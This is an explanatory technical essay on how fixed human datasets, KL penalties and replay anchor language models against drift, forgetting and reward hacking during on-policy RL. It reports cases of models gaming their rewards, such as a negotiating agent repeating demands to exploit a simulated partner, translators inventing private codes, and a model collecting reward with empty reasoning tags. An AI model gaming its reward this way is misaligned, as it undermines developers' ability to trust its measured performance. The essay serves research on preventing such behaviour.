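# Fixed human datasets as anchors against drift during on-policy reinforcement learning

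## What drifts when a model learns from its own outputs

On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs. The current model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of language models use RL after pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next word of ordinary text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate example answers. The score guides RL, so behaviour that the score doesn't measure can change. An anchor dataset is a fixed set of human demonstrations, preference judgements or ordinary text, used during RL to pull the model towards the behaviour recorded in the data.

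### Sample, score, update

RL researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output. In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and samples one or more responses, and each response gets a reward. The optimiser then raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. The updated policy samples the next batch of responses.

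Two algorithms recur in work on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which removes the incentive to move an output's probability more than a set fraction (20%, say) from its value at the start of the update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and grades each reward r against the rest of the group:

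$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that calculating advantages this way avoids the need for the extra network that PPO uses to estimate its baseline. GRPO shares PPO's limit on step size, but this limit doesn't anchor the policy, because each step is measured from a recent version of the policy. Many small steps in one direction can therefore still carry it a long way.

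The reward can come from a learned reward model, a network that developers typically fit to human preference judgements so that it predicts how good a response is. Or it can come from an automatic verifier. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual verifier in one line: the reward is 1 if the response matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

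The choice between a reward model and a verifier matters for drift because a reward model has seen only a finite sample of outputs, while the policy keeps changing. The DeepSeekMath team worried that an old reward model might no longer be adequate as training progressed, so in one variant they retrained it on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% historical data. A verifier does not become outdated in this way, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, judges verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation. But a verifier that checks only the final answer does not constrain the text before it.

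RL is meant to move a model some distance from its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* compares fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers when those answers are sampled from the frozen SFT model and when they are sampled from the current policy. The two methods performed similarly early in training, but sampling from the current policy performed clearly better later, once its answers differed more from the SFT model's. An anchor resists both useful and harmful movement, which is why its weight matters so much.

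### Reward hacking, forgetting and language drift

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, without raising the true reward, the quality that the score stands for. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies it in mathematical reasoning, where a model can gain reward through shortcuts instead of solving the problem. The proxy reward curve looks normal during hacking, so detecting it requires measuring the true reward separately.

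Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before. It can accompany a real improvement on the target task, and it shows up only in tests of things the RL run did not train. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the common name "alignment tax" when preference scores improve but results on other language tasks fall. Forgetting does not require a flawed reward, and *DeepSeekMath* gives a clean example from continued pretraining, without any RL. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 40.0% on MBPP, a set of programming exercises, after training on 400 billion tokens of code, then 17.0% after training on another 150 billion tokens of mathematics. When the team mixed the code and mathematics in a single stage, the model scored 39.4%.

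Language drift is the loss of human-like language or human conventions. Words change meaning, grammar decays, or two models develop a code that people cannot follow. Detecting it requires comparing the models' output with human text or, better, having a person communicate with them.

The literature often groups these problems together. In a footnote to *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) use "reward over-optimization" to cover reward hacking, language drift and overfitting. Hacking and language drift did occur together in one of their experiments. They trained a Llama 2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and nothing to keep the model close to its starting point. It reached near-optimal reward, but another language model, acting as judge, rated the naturalness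 of its text close to zero. These problems can also occur separately. A maths model can exploit a shortcut while still writing good English, and a model can lose its programming skill without exploiting the reward. An anchor that fixes one problem may therefore do nothing for another.

### Negotiators and translators

In dialogue research, language drift was the first of these problems that researchers treated with a fixed human dataset. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between crowd workers. In each negotiation, two people saw the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and had to agree in writing on how to divide them. Each person had a private set of values for the items, adding up to 10, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate these dialogues, then improved it with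 RL by having it bargain with a copy of itself and rewarding it for the points it won.

When they updated both copies, the language diverged from human language. They made two changes. They froze the partner at its imitation-trained state, and after every four RL updates they made one supervised update on the human dialogues. (The supervised step also used a learning rate of 0.5 against 0.1 for the RL steps, so the one-in-four ratio understates the anchor's pull.)

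Perplexity on human test dialogues, a measure of how badly the model predicts what people wrote, still rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that this need not mean worse language, since a tougher bargainer says different things. They did not compare against an RL agent trained without the supervised updates, so their results don't show how much those updates contributed.

The bargaining scores show a different weakness. Against the frozen partner, the RL agent averaged 7.1 points to the partner's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3, below the plain imitation model's 4.7, and 67.3% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitation model. Agents optimized for the score tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on humans, who often walked away. Supervised updates on human dialogues did not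 prevent this behavior, which is closer to reward hacking than to language drift because the sentences were mostly fluent.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game that makes drift easier to measure. One agent translates French into English, another translates that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. Both agents began with supervised training on translated TED talks and then played the game on image captions. The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale up to 100. Policy-gradient training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. One model came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples where the human caption contained "child". Others produced strings like "table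 table table", which the partner still translated into the right German.

The private code added surprisingly little to the German score, which already reached 22.37 when the English speaker was frozen and only the German translator learned. When Lee and colleagues added two constraints to the reward, a language model's score for plausible English and a score for matching the captioned image, German rose further to 28.08, with English at 24.75. However, an anchor that takes the form of a score can also be exploited. With the language-model score alone, the agents overused quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train many language models and rare in captions.

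### Two directions of divergence

The remedies of this period differ in whose outputs they check, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses this difference precisely. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which of the two supplies the samples. In what follows, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\pi_D$ is the distribution behind a dataset, x is a prompt and y is a response.

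Reverse KL takes samples from the policy and asks how improbable the reference model finds them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Forward KL takes samples from the data and asks how improbable the policy finds them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\log \pi_D(y\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

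Lambert explains that the usual KL penalty in RL is a reverse KL, while minimising the SFT loss on a dataset is equivalent to minimising the forward KL to it. Suppose people answer a question in two ways, half the time each, and RL pushes the policy to a 99-to-1 split. Relative to the human split, the reverse KL is about 0.64 and the forward KL about 1.61 (in natural-log units). If the policy then drops the rarer answer completely, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL goes to infinity. A loss on human data therefore strongly penalises the policy for losing anything in the data. But because this loss is not computed on the policy's own samples, it provides no direct check on strange behaviour in situations that the data leave out.

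### What a fixed dataset held in place, and what it missed

In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) called any mixture of self-play updates and supervised updates on a fixed expert dataset "supervised self-play". They argued for combining the two because the language we want must both agree with the human examples and earn a high reward. They found it best to use the human data for supervised training before any self-play.

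In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) then tested three weights for the anchor in the French–English–German game by adding the supervised loss on the original human translations to the game's loss. They also tested their own alternative, seeded iterated learning, in which a copy of the agent trains on the game for a while and then generates a new dataset. The original agent imitates this dataset, and the cycle repeats.

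| Training | Anchor data | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU (language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | none | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| Game only | none | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| Supervised loss, weight 0.1 | human translations | 27.43 | 19.16 |
| Supervised loss, weight 1 | human translations | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| Supervised loss, weight 5 | human translations | 24.64 | 30.84 |
| Seeded iterated learning | machine-written, renewed each cycle | 28.29 | 29.40 |

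At a weight of 1, the human data restored the English without hurting performance on the task. At a weight of 5, it erased nearly a quarter of the gain in German. These agents learned by passing gradients straight through the English message (a Gumbel-softmax estimator) instead of by policy gradients, so the numbers do not transfer directly to PPO or GRPO. Each figure also comes from the point in training when German was at its best, so the figures don't show what happened later.

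*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that English under the supervised loss collapsed suddenly and reproducibly after about 150,000 steps. The gradients of the supervised loss and the game were roughly at right angles early in training, but began to point in opposite directions when the collapse occurred. The researchers suspect the cause was a mismatch between the anchor data (TED talks) and the task (image captions), though they call the exact mechanism unclear. Giving the supervised loss a larger weight mostly delayed the collapse, and it lowered the task score. Applying the supervised loss only to the temporary copy in seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse in their runs. A short pilot run can therefore make an anchor look safer than it is, because it may end before a collapse occurs.

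BLEU does not measure whether a person would understand the message. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested this in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar images and a listener must pick it out, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They compared a KL penalty with a supervised loss on human-written captions, then replaced the trained listener with humans.

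| Speaker | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no RL | 77% | 78% |
| RL, no anchor | 82% | 62% |
| RL with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| RL with caption loss, weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% |
| RL with caption loss, weight 1 | 90% | 69% |

Both anchors did better than no anchor, and they performed about equally well with human listeners. Neither matched the captioning model that had no RL training. The KL penalty repaired nearly all the damage on an automatic measure of fluency, so fluency was a poor guide to whether people understood the speaker. The best learned speaker kept the captioning model frozen and used RL only to choose among its sentences. With this speaker, people picked the right image 86% of the time.

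Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three forms of language drift. Structural drift damages grammar and fluency. Semantic drift detaches words from what they describe. In pragmatic drift, messages stay fluent and accurate, but the speaker and listener come to read more into them than a human would. To isolate pragmatic drift, they restricted a speaker to choosing among human-written captions of the target image, so every message was fluent and true. When RL updated only the part that chose the caption, the trained listener picked the target image 88% of the time and humans 92%. When RL also updated both agents' vision networks, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and humans' fell to 88%. In one game, the trained listener picked the target from the caption "Mike has a hat", even though it was true of both images.

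This is also reward hacking by the definitions above, since the proxy (the trained listener's success) went up while the true reward (human understanding) went down. It is the most awkward result of the period for anyone relying on human text as an anchor, because every sentence was already written by humans and a loss on human sentences had nothing to correct.

### Four families of anchor

Four kinds of remedy run through the later work on large language models.

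- An imitation loss on fixed data adds to the RL objective the negative log-probability that the policy gives to a set of demonstrations, multiplied by a weight γ.
- A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a cost, with weight β, for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before RL.
- Pretraining-loss mixing adds the next-word loss on ordinary pretraining text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.
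- Replay trains the policy again on stored examples from earlier in training, here its own past successes.

An anchor is fixed if its contents are set before RL starts and do not change as the policy changes. This excludes seeded iterated learning, which rewrites its dataset every cycle. Its agents predicted human text less well than those trained with the supervised loss. The definition also excludes a reference model that moves. In its iterative variant of GRPO, the DeepSeekMath team reset the reference to the current policy at each round, so the penalty limited drift within a round but not drift from earlier rounds. New human judgements of the policy's latest outputs are excluded too. They may be better evidence, but collecting them is a recurring expense.

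Replay data is only partly fixed. The stored answers don't change, but the collection grows as the policy produces new successful answers. Replay can therefore preserve an ability without using any human text. A fixed dataset can also be written entirely by another model, in which case it keeps the policy close to that model's habits.

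## Deciding whether a run needs an anchor

An anchor can slow useful learning, and someone has to collect the human data. Many runs may not need one, because on-policy RL tends to keep the model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. However, the evidence for this concerns forgetting and comes mostly from runs with automatic verifiers, so it has little bearing on reward hacking.

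### The case that RL restrains itself

On-policy RL can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and most of these were already likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this biases RL towards solutions near the original model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, on the same prompts. The GRPO runs used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty.

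Because any method can forget less by learning less, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared forgetting at equal performance on the new task. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. RL left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged as it learned. SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks.

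They then searched for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best was a forward KL divergence measured on the new task alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here τ is the new task, π₀ is the model before training and π is the model after it. This is easy to measure because it requires no data from old tasks. But the R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes for the relationship comes from a toy experiment. Researchers trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further only on telling odd digits from even ones while tracking its accuracy on clothing. In the language-model runs, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates.

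In the toy experiment, the researchers also worked out which labels would solve the odd–even task with the smallest possible KL from the original network. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Fixed data, including anchor datasets, therefore need not cause forgetting if they train behaviour close to what the model already does.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task (instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown) and tested it on the others, plus competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. A larger Llama model wrote the SFT answers, so this was not a test of human demonstrations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the changes in percentage points were:

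| Target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: average drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

These GRPO runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between learning and forgetting barely changed, except for the Llama models on instruction following. They also found that SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. They attribute RL's stability mainly to on-policy data and little of it to the penalty.

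They are less convinced that KL explains forgetting. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52 across their runs. On general knowledge, for example, SFT on the larger model's answers gave the smallest Llama a higher KL than SFT on its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), but lowered its scores on other tasks by less (28.9 points against 34.6). In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, they found that RL began to cause forgetting once the target was far enough from anything the policy already produced.

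### Unfamiliar tasks, and equal drift with unequal forgetting

That simulation anticipates the main objection. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies used tasks the models may have met in pretraining, which would make old abilities easier to keep. They assembled five vision-language tasks released between May and October 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They then trained Qwen3-VL models on the tasks one after another. None of the runs used an anchor dataset, and the study measured forgetting, not reward hacking. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

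| Training | Mean accuracy just after learning each task | Mean accuracy after all five |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO (a later variant of GRPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO (Luo and colleagues' method) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL still forgot less than SFT, as the earlier papers found, but its losses were large. After training on all five tasks, the GRPO model scored 15.3% on navigation, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. Its average on eleven outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%.

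Luo and colleagues blame the place where GRPO measures its KL penalty. It computes the penalty on prompts from the current task, while forgetting comes from changed behaviour on earlier ones. They prove a bound on the loss of expected reward J on an old task:

$$|J_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi) - J_{\text{old}}(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi,\pi)}$$

Here π̃ is the policy after the old task, π is the current policy, B is the range of the reward, and H is the maximum response length in tokens. The last term is the average KL per token on the old task's prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the bound is informative only if this average is below 0.002. The bound is more useful for deciding where to measure drift than as a safety threshold.

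The KL penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points at this model size but reduced learning by 0.7 points. Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain in final accuracy across their three model sizes. CPO instead penalises changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, and it needs no stored data.

A small study by Nie (2026), *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, raises a different doubt, about whether any single measure of drift can predict forgetting. Nie trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After a deliberately harsh SFT run, the model kept 83% of its original scores on two other benchmarks. Nie then used this damaged model to teach a fresh copy of the original, which wrote the beginnings of answers and learned from the teacher's continuations. The copy drifted almost exactly as far as the SFT model (0.01092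 against 0.01093) but kept 95% of the original scores. An RL run drifted by 0.01098 and kept 99%.

Nie measured drift by comparing the words in the models' outputs, not by KL, so the result does not refute *RL's Razor*. The study also tested only one tiny model. But a gentle SFT run in the same study retained everything and raised the GSM8K score from 44.8% to 51.2%, while RL raised it to 47.2%. This is a good reason not to treat SFT as harmful in itself.

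### Why recent recipes drop the KL penalty

Several developers have stopped penalising distance from a reference model. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI reports removing the KL term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training models to carry out tasks at a computer's command line, gives the clearest account of the trade-off. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. He argues that the main danger in such runs is a mismatch between two versions of the policy. One piece of software generates the responses and another computes the updates, sometimes after the policy has changed, so the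 two can assign different probabilities to the same token. In the Tmax runs, instability increased beyond ten assistant turns and was absent below five. The team's algorithm deals with the mismatch, which human demonstrations would not remove, by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions.

Dropping the KL penalty doesn't always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without it easily collapsed, while a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests the type of task may be the reason.

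The GLM-5 recipe also has an anchor, although it omits the KL penalty from one earlier stage. Its final stage uses frozen checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers, to recover skills that later training had eroded. The policy answers prompts from those earlier stages, and each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the policy's own. Averaged over the policy's samples, that advantage is the negative of a reverse KL to the teacher. The final stage therefore trains the policy almost entirely with a KL penalty, applied on old prompts, where Luo and colleagues argue that drift should be controlled.

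### When the reward is a learned model

The argument for dropping the penalty depends on a reward that can be optimized hard without causing bad behaviour, and a learned reward model rarely meets that condition. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions and for a success-or-failure reward, that policy-gradient training converges to the policy nearest the start among those that always succeed. If the scorer counts an exploit as a success, that group also includes policies that use the exploit. A reward model with graded scores adds a further problem. Good answers seldom tie, so training can keep moving the policy towards slightly higher scores long after its answers are good enough.

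On-policy sampling also gives only limited protection against rare exploits. Each TMax run sampled at least 256 responses per step for 500 steps, or at least 128,000 in total. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses would appear about 13 times in such a run. Under GRPO's formula, a single success in a group of 32 gets an advantage of about 5.6, so a few appearances could be enough to make the exploit common.

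Zhipu AI's choices fit this distinction. Its general-purpose RL stage combines fixed rules with learned reward models, some of which it describes as more prone to hacking. It added responses written by human experts to this stage as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", because training only on model-written responses tended to produce verbose and formulaic text. Its description of the stage doesn't include how heavily the human responses were weighted or a comparison without them, so we know that one developer thought they were necessary but not how well they worked.

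The need for an anchor depends on how far the score can be trusted, whether it comes from a network or from code. Automatic verifiers can be unreliable too. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit their machine-written tasks, it judged 76.4% of the verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that 10.9% of the tasks leaked the answer. They repaired or dropped the faulty tasks before training. In the visual-spatial study, the model earned reward with empty reasoning sections, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it sometimes added more empty tags.

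### What to measure first

A pilot run without an anchor can show which kind of damage, if any, needs correcting. It should last as long as the planned run, since a collapse can come late, as it did in Lu and colleagues' translation game.

**Proxy reward against true reward.** At regular checkpoints, people or a check that played no part in training should score a sample of responses without seeing the proxy reward. If the proxy keeps rising while the independent score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. If the reward comes from a verifier, it makes sense to read a random sample of the responses that passed. If 5% of passing responses use a trick, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

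**Loss on held-out human data** is the imitation loss on human examples that the run never trains on. It helps to track this loss separately for prompts like the RL task and prompts unlike it. A rise is a reason to look at the outputs, but it doesn't prove harm. Neither does a rise in KL. Lambert shows a run without a penalty in which the reward climbed while KL rose and then fluctuated, and he considers this healthy.

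**The worst-k curve.** Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, a study of anchors made from random tokens, introduced this measure after finding that RL on one domain could cut a single outside benchmark by up to 67% while the average stayed flat. For each benchmark b outside the training task, calculate the relative change in score, then average the k worst changes:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{s_b^{\text{tuned}} - s_b^{\text{base}}}{s_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}_k}\Delta_b$$

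Here $\mathcal{B}_k$ is the set of k benchmarks with the lowest changes. Suppose five benchmarks change by +8%, +5%, +2%, 0% and −40%. Worst-1 is −40%, worst-2 is −20% and worst-3 is about −12.7%. The curve reaches the ordinary average at worst-5, which is −5% and might look tolerable on its own.

Luo and colleagues' results show why this is useful. Their CPO method raised the average on the eleven outside benchmarks from 59.5% to 64.3%, but accuracy on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%, giving a Worst-1 of about −28%.

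Some of the worst-k figure will be noise. If the model's true performance on eleven benchmarks hasn't changed, but the measured changes have a standard deviation of 2%, worst-1 will be about −3% by chance. Repeated evaluations of the original model show how large this effect is. The curve also doesn't show damage to abilities that no benchmark tests.

**Attained gain and unrecovered loss.** Average accuracy on the target task can rise while the policy forgets how to solve particular problems. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, a study of replay, separate the two. Let m(q,t) be the probability that the policy answers prompt q correctly at checkpoint t, and m*(q,t) the highest value it has reached so far. Then:

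$$G(t) = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t) - m(q,0)], \qquad F(t) = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)]$$

The net change in accuracy is the attained gain, G, minus the unrecovered loss, F. In one run on competition mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, G was 28.2 points, but the policy had lost 17.5 points (F) from its best performance on individual prompts. Because overall accuracy showed only the net gain of 10.7 points, the run looked like steady progress.

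This measure needs many samples per prompt. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving a prompt at each of two checkpoints, and we sample it once at each. The better of the two results averages 75%, so the calculated unrecovered loss averages 25 points when the true loss is zero. A low value can also mislead. In a run on letter-for-digit arithmetic puzzles, unrecovered loss on test prompts was only 0.2 points, mainly because the policy had largely stopped learning within 150 steps.

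### When an anchor is worth its cost

For a short run on one familiar task with a well-audited verifier, the evidence favours starting without an anchor and continuing to measure. A KL penalty is not free even when it leaves the reward alone: Kumar and colleagues found that GRPO with one took 37% longer per step than GSPO. An anchor becomes worth its cost when the pilot shows damage and these conditions hold:

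- The damage exceeds evaluation noise and affects something that users need. A drop in a single benchmark can be enough, even if the average rises.
- Stopping earlier would give up too much. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a penalty for diverging from the initial model prevented collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training barely improved the final result. Saving an earlier checkpoint would have been nearly as good.
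- Repairing the reward would not be enough. If a verifier accepts empty reasoning, correcting the verifier removes the incentive, while an anchor only opposes it.
- The anchor contains the behaviour at risk. Shen and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved most of the range of solvable problems in coding, where the original model could already solve nearly all of what it would ever solve, given 64 attempts. It worked less well in mathematics, where the policy had more to learn. Human data have the same limitation if they leave out the abilities that the run is damaging.

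The threshold for adding an anchor should be lower when the reward is learned, especially if human checks are too slow or expensive to run often. The policy may spend thousands of updates learning to exploit the learned reward before people notice that the true reward has fallen. In that case it is reasonable to include an anchor from the start and compare against a run without one.

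## Adding the loss on a fixed dataset to the RL objective

The most direct way to use a fixed dataset as an anchor is to keep training on it while RL runs. The policy then maximises a sum of two expectations:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

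Here P is the set of RL prompts and D is the anchor dataset. The left-hand part is ordinary RL with a KL penalty, which disappears if β is zero. The right-hand part is the imitation loss, negated because J is maximised. The same formula covers both demonstrations and ordinary text if a passage of pretraining text is treated as a response to an empty prompt, as in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

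### One update

1. Draw a batch of prompts from P and let the current policy write responses to them.
2. Score the responses, turn the scores into advantages and compute the RL gradient.
3. Draw a batch of examples from D and compute the gradient of the log-probability that the policy gives to each recorded token, given the recorded tokens before it.
4. Multiply the anchor gradient by γ, add it to the RL gradient and take one optimiser step.

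The third step requires no sampling or scoring, so each anchor example takes little compute. The effect of a given γ depends on how the code averages the loss. If it averages over tokens, long texts count for more than short ones, so Song and colleagues set the share of each data source in tokens. If anchor passages average 1,000 tokens and RL responses average 4,000, an even split of tokens requires four passages per response. One passage per response would give the anchor only a fifth of the tokens.

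Their trainer applies a single loss to both the static data and the RL responses. Every token of static data gets a weight of 1. A correct RL response gets a weight of 1 divided by the fraction of correct samples for its prompt, and a wrong response gets 0, so a single correct response out of four gets a weight of 4. This works because they use MaxRL, an RL variant whose gradient for a prompt is the average imitation gradient over the policy's own correct responses. RL in this form is imitation of the responses scored as correct, so setting the anchor weight means choosing how to mix two datasets.

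### The imitation loss is a forward KL

The forward KL from the data to the policy splits into two pieces, as Lambert shows:

$$\begin{aligned}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta)&=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log\pi_D(y\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]\\&=-H(\pi_D)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)\end{aligned}$$

H is the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied people's responses to the same prompt are. It does not depend on the model's parameters θ, so the imitation loss and the forward KL have the same gradient and are minimized by the same θ. The imitation loss does not fall to zero on varied human data because even a perfect copy of the people who wrote the data would have a loss of H. A rise in the loss during a run is informative, but there is little to learn from its absolute level.

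The amount of old behaviour that a forward KL preserves is easy to calculate when there is no reward, but adding a reward changes the calculation. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models a policy as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. Imitating only new data drives the old behaviour's share to zero. If a fraction λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, its share at the optimum is also λ, so training on 10% old data preserves a 10% share.

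### Three responses, one of them a hack

Consider one prompt with three possible responses. A is a good answer with a proxy reward of 1, B is a hack with a proxy reward of 2, and C is a human answer with a proxy reward of 0. People gave A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, and nobody gave B. Let q(y) be the share of response y in the human data, and leave out the KL penalty. The policy should maximise

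$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)+\gamma\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

Introducing a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives, for any response in the data,

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\gamma\,q(y)}{\mu-r(y)}$$

B does not appear in the data, so its probability can be positive only if μ equals its reward of 2. With γ at 0.5, A gets 0.5 × 0.6 / (2 − 1) = 0.30 and C gets 0.5 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.10. The remaining 0.60 goes to B, the hack. More generally, the hack's probability is 1 − 0.8γ, which reaches zero only when γ is 1.25.

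| Response | Proxy reward | Share of human data | Optimum at γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60% | 6% | 30% | 75% | 69% |
| B (hack) | 2 | 0% | 92% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 40% | 2% | 10% | 25% | 31% |

Multiplying the optimality condition by π(y) and summing over the responses shows that the multiplier μ equals r̄ + γ, where r̄ is the policy's average proxy reward. A response that is absent from the data therefore keeps nonzero probability only if its reward is γ above that average. When γ is 0.5, the average is 1.5, and the hack's reward of 2 is 0.5 higher.

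The weight needed therefore depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling all three rewards doubles the threshold to 2.5. If only the hack's reward rises, from 2 to 5, the threshold rises to about 4.35. An anchor that controls a small exploit may be far too weak for a large one that the policy finds later in the run.

Exploits that score the same as human answers are much easier to remove. If B earned 1, the same as A, any positive γ would eliminate it at the optimum, because A's probability is finite only if μ exceeds 1. This matters for pass-or-fail verifiers, where an exploit can't score higher than a correct human answer. But if the verifier rejects every human answer to the prompt and accepts the exploit, the exploit survives until γ reaches 1.

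Contaminated data can undo much of the protection. If 2% of the human responses had been the hack and 38% had been C, the optimal policy at a γ of 1.25 would produce the hack about 14% of the time instead of never.

The anchor would suppress B just as strongly if B were a real improvement that no human had thought of, rather than a hack. It would also keep C in the policy whether or not C deserved its low score. The data term only distinguishes what people did from what they didn't do, so its usefulness depends on whether people's habits are a better guide than the proxy reward.

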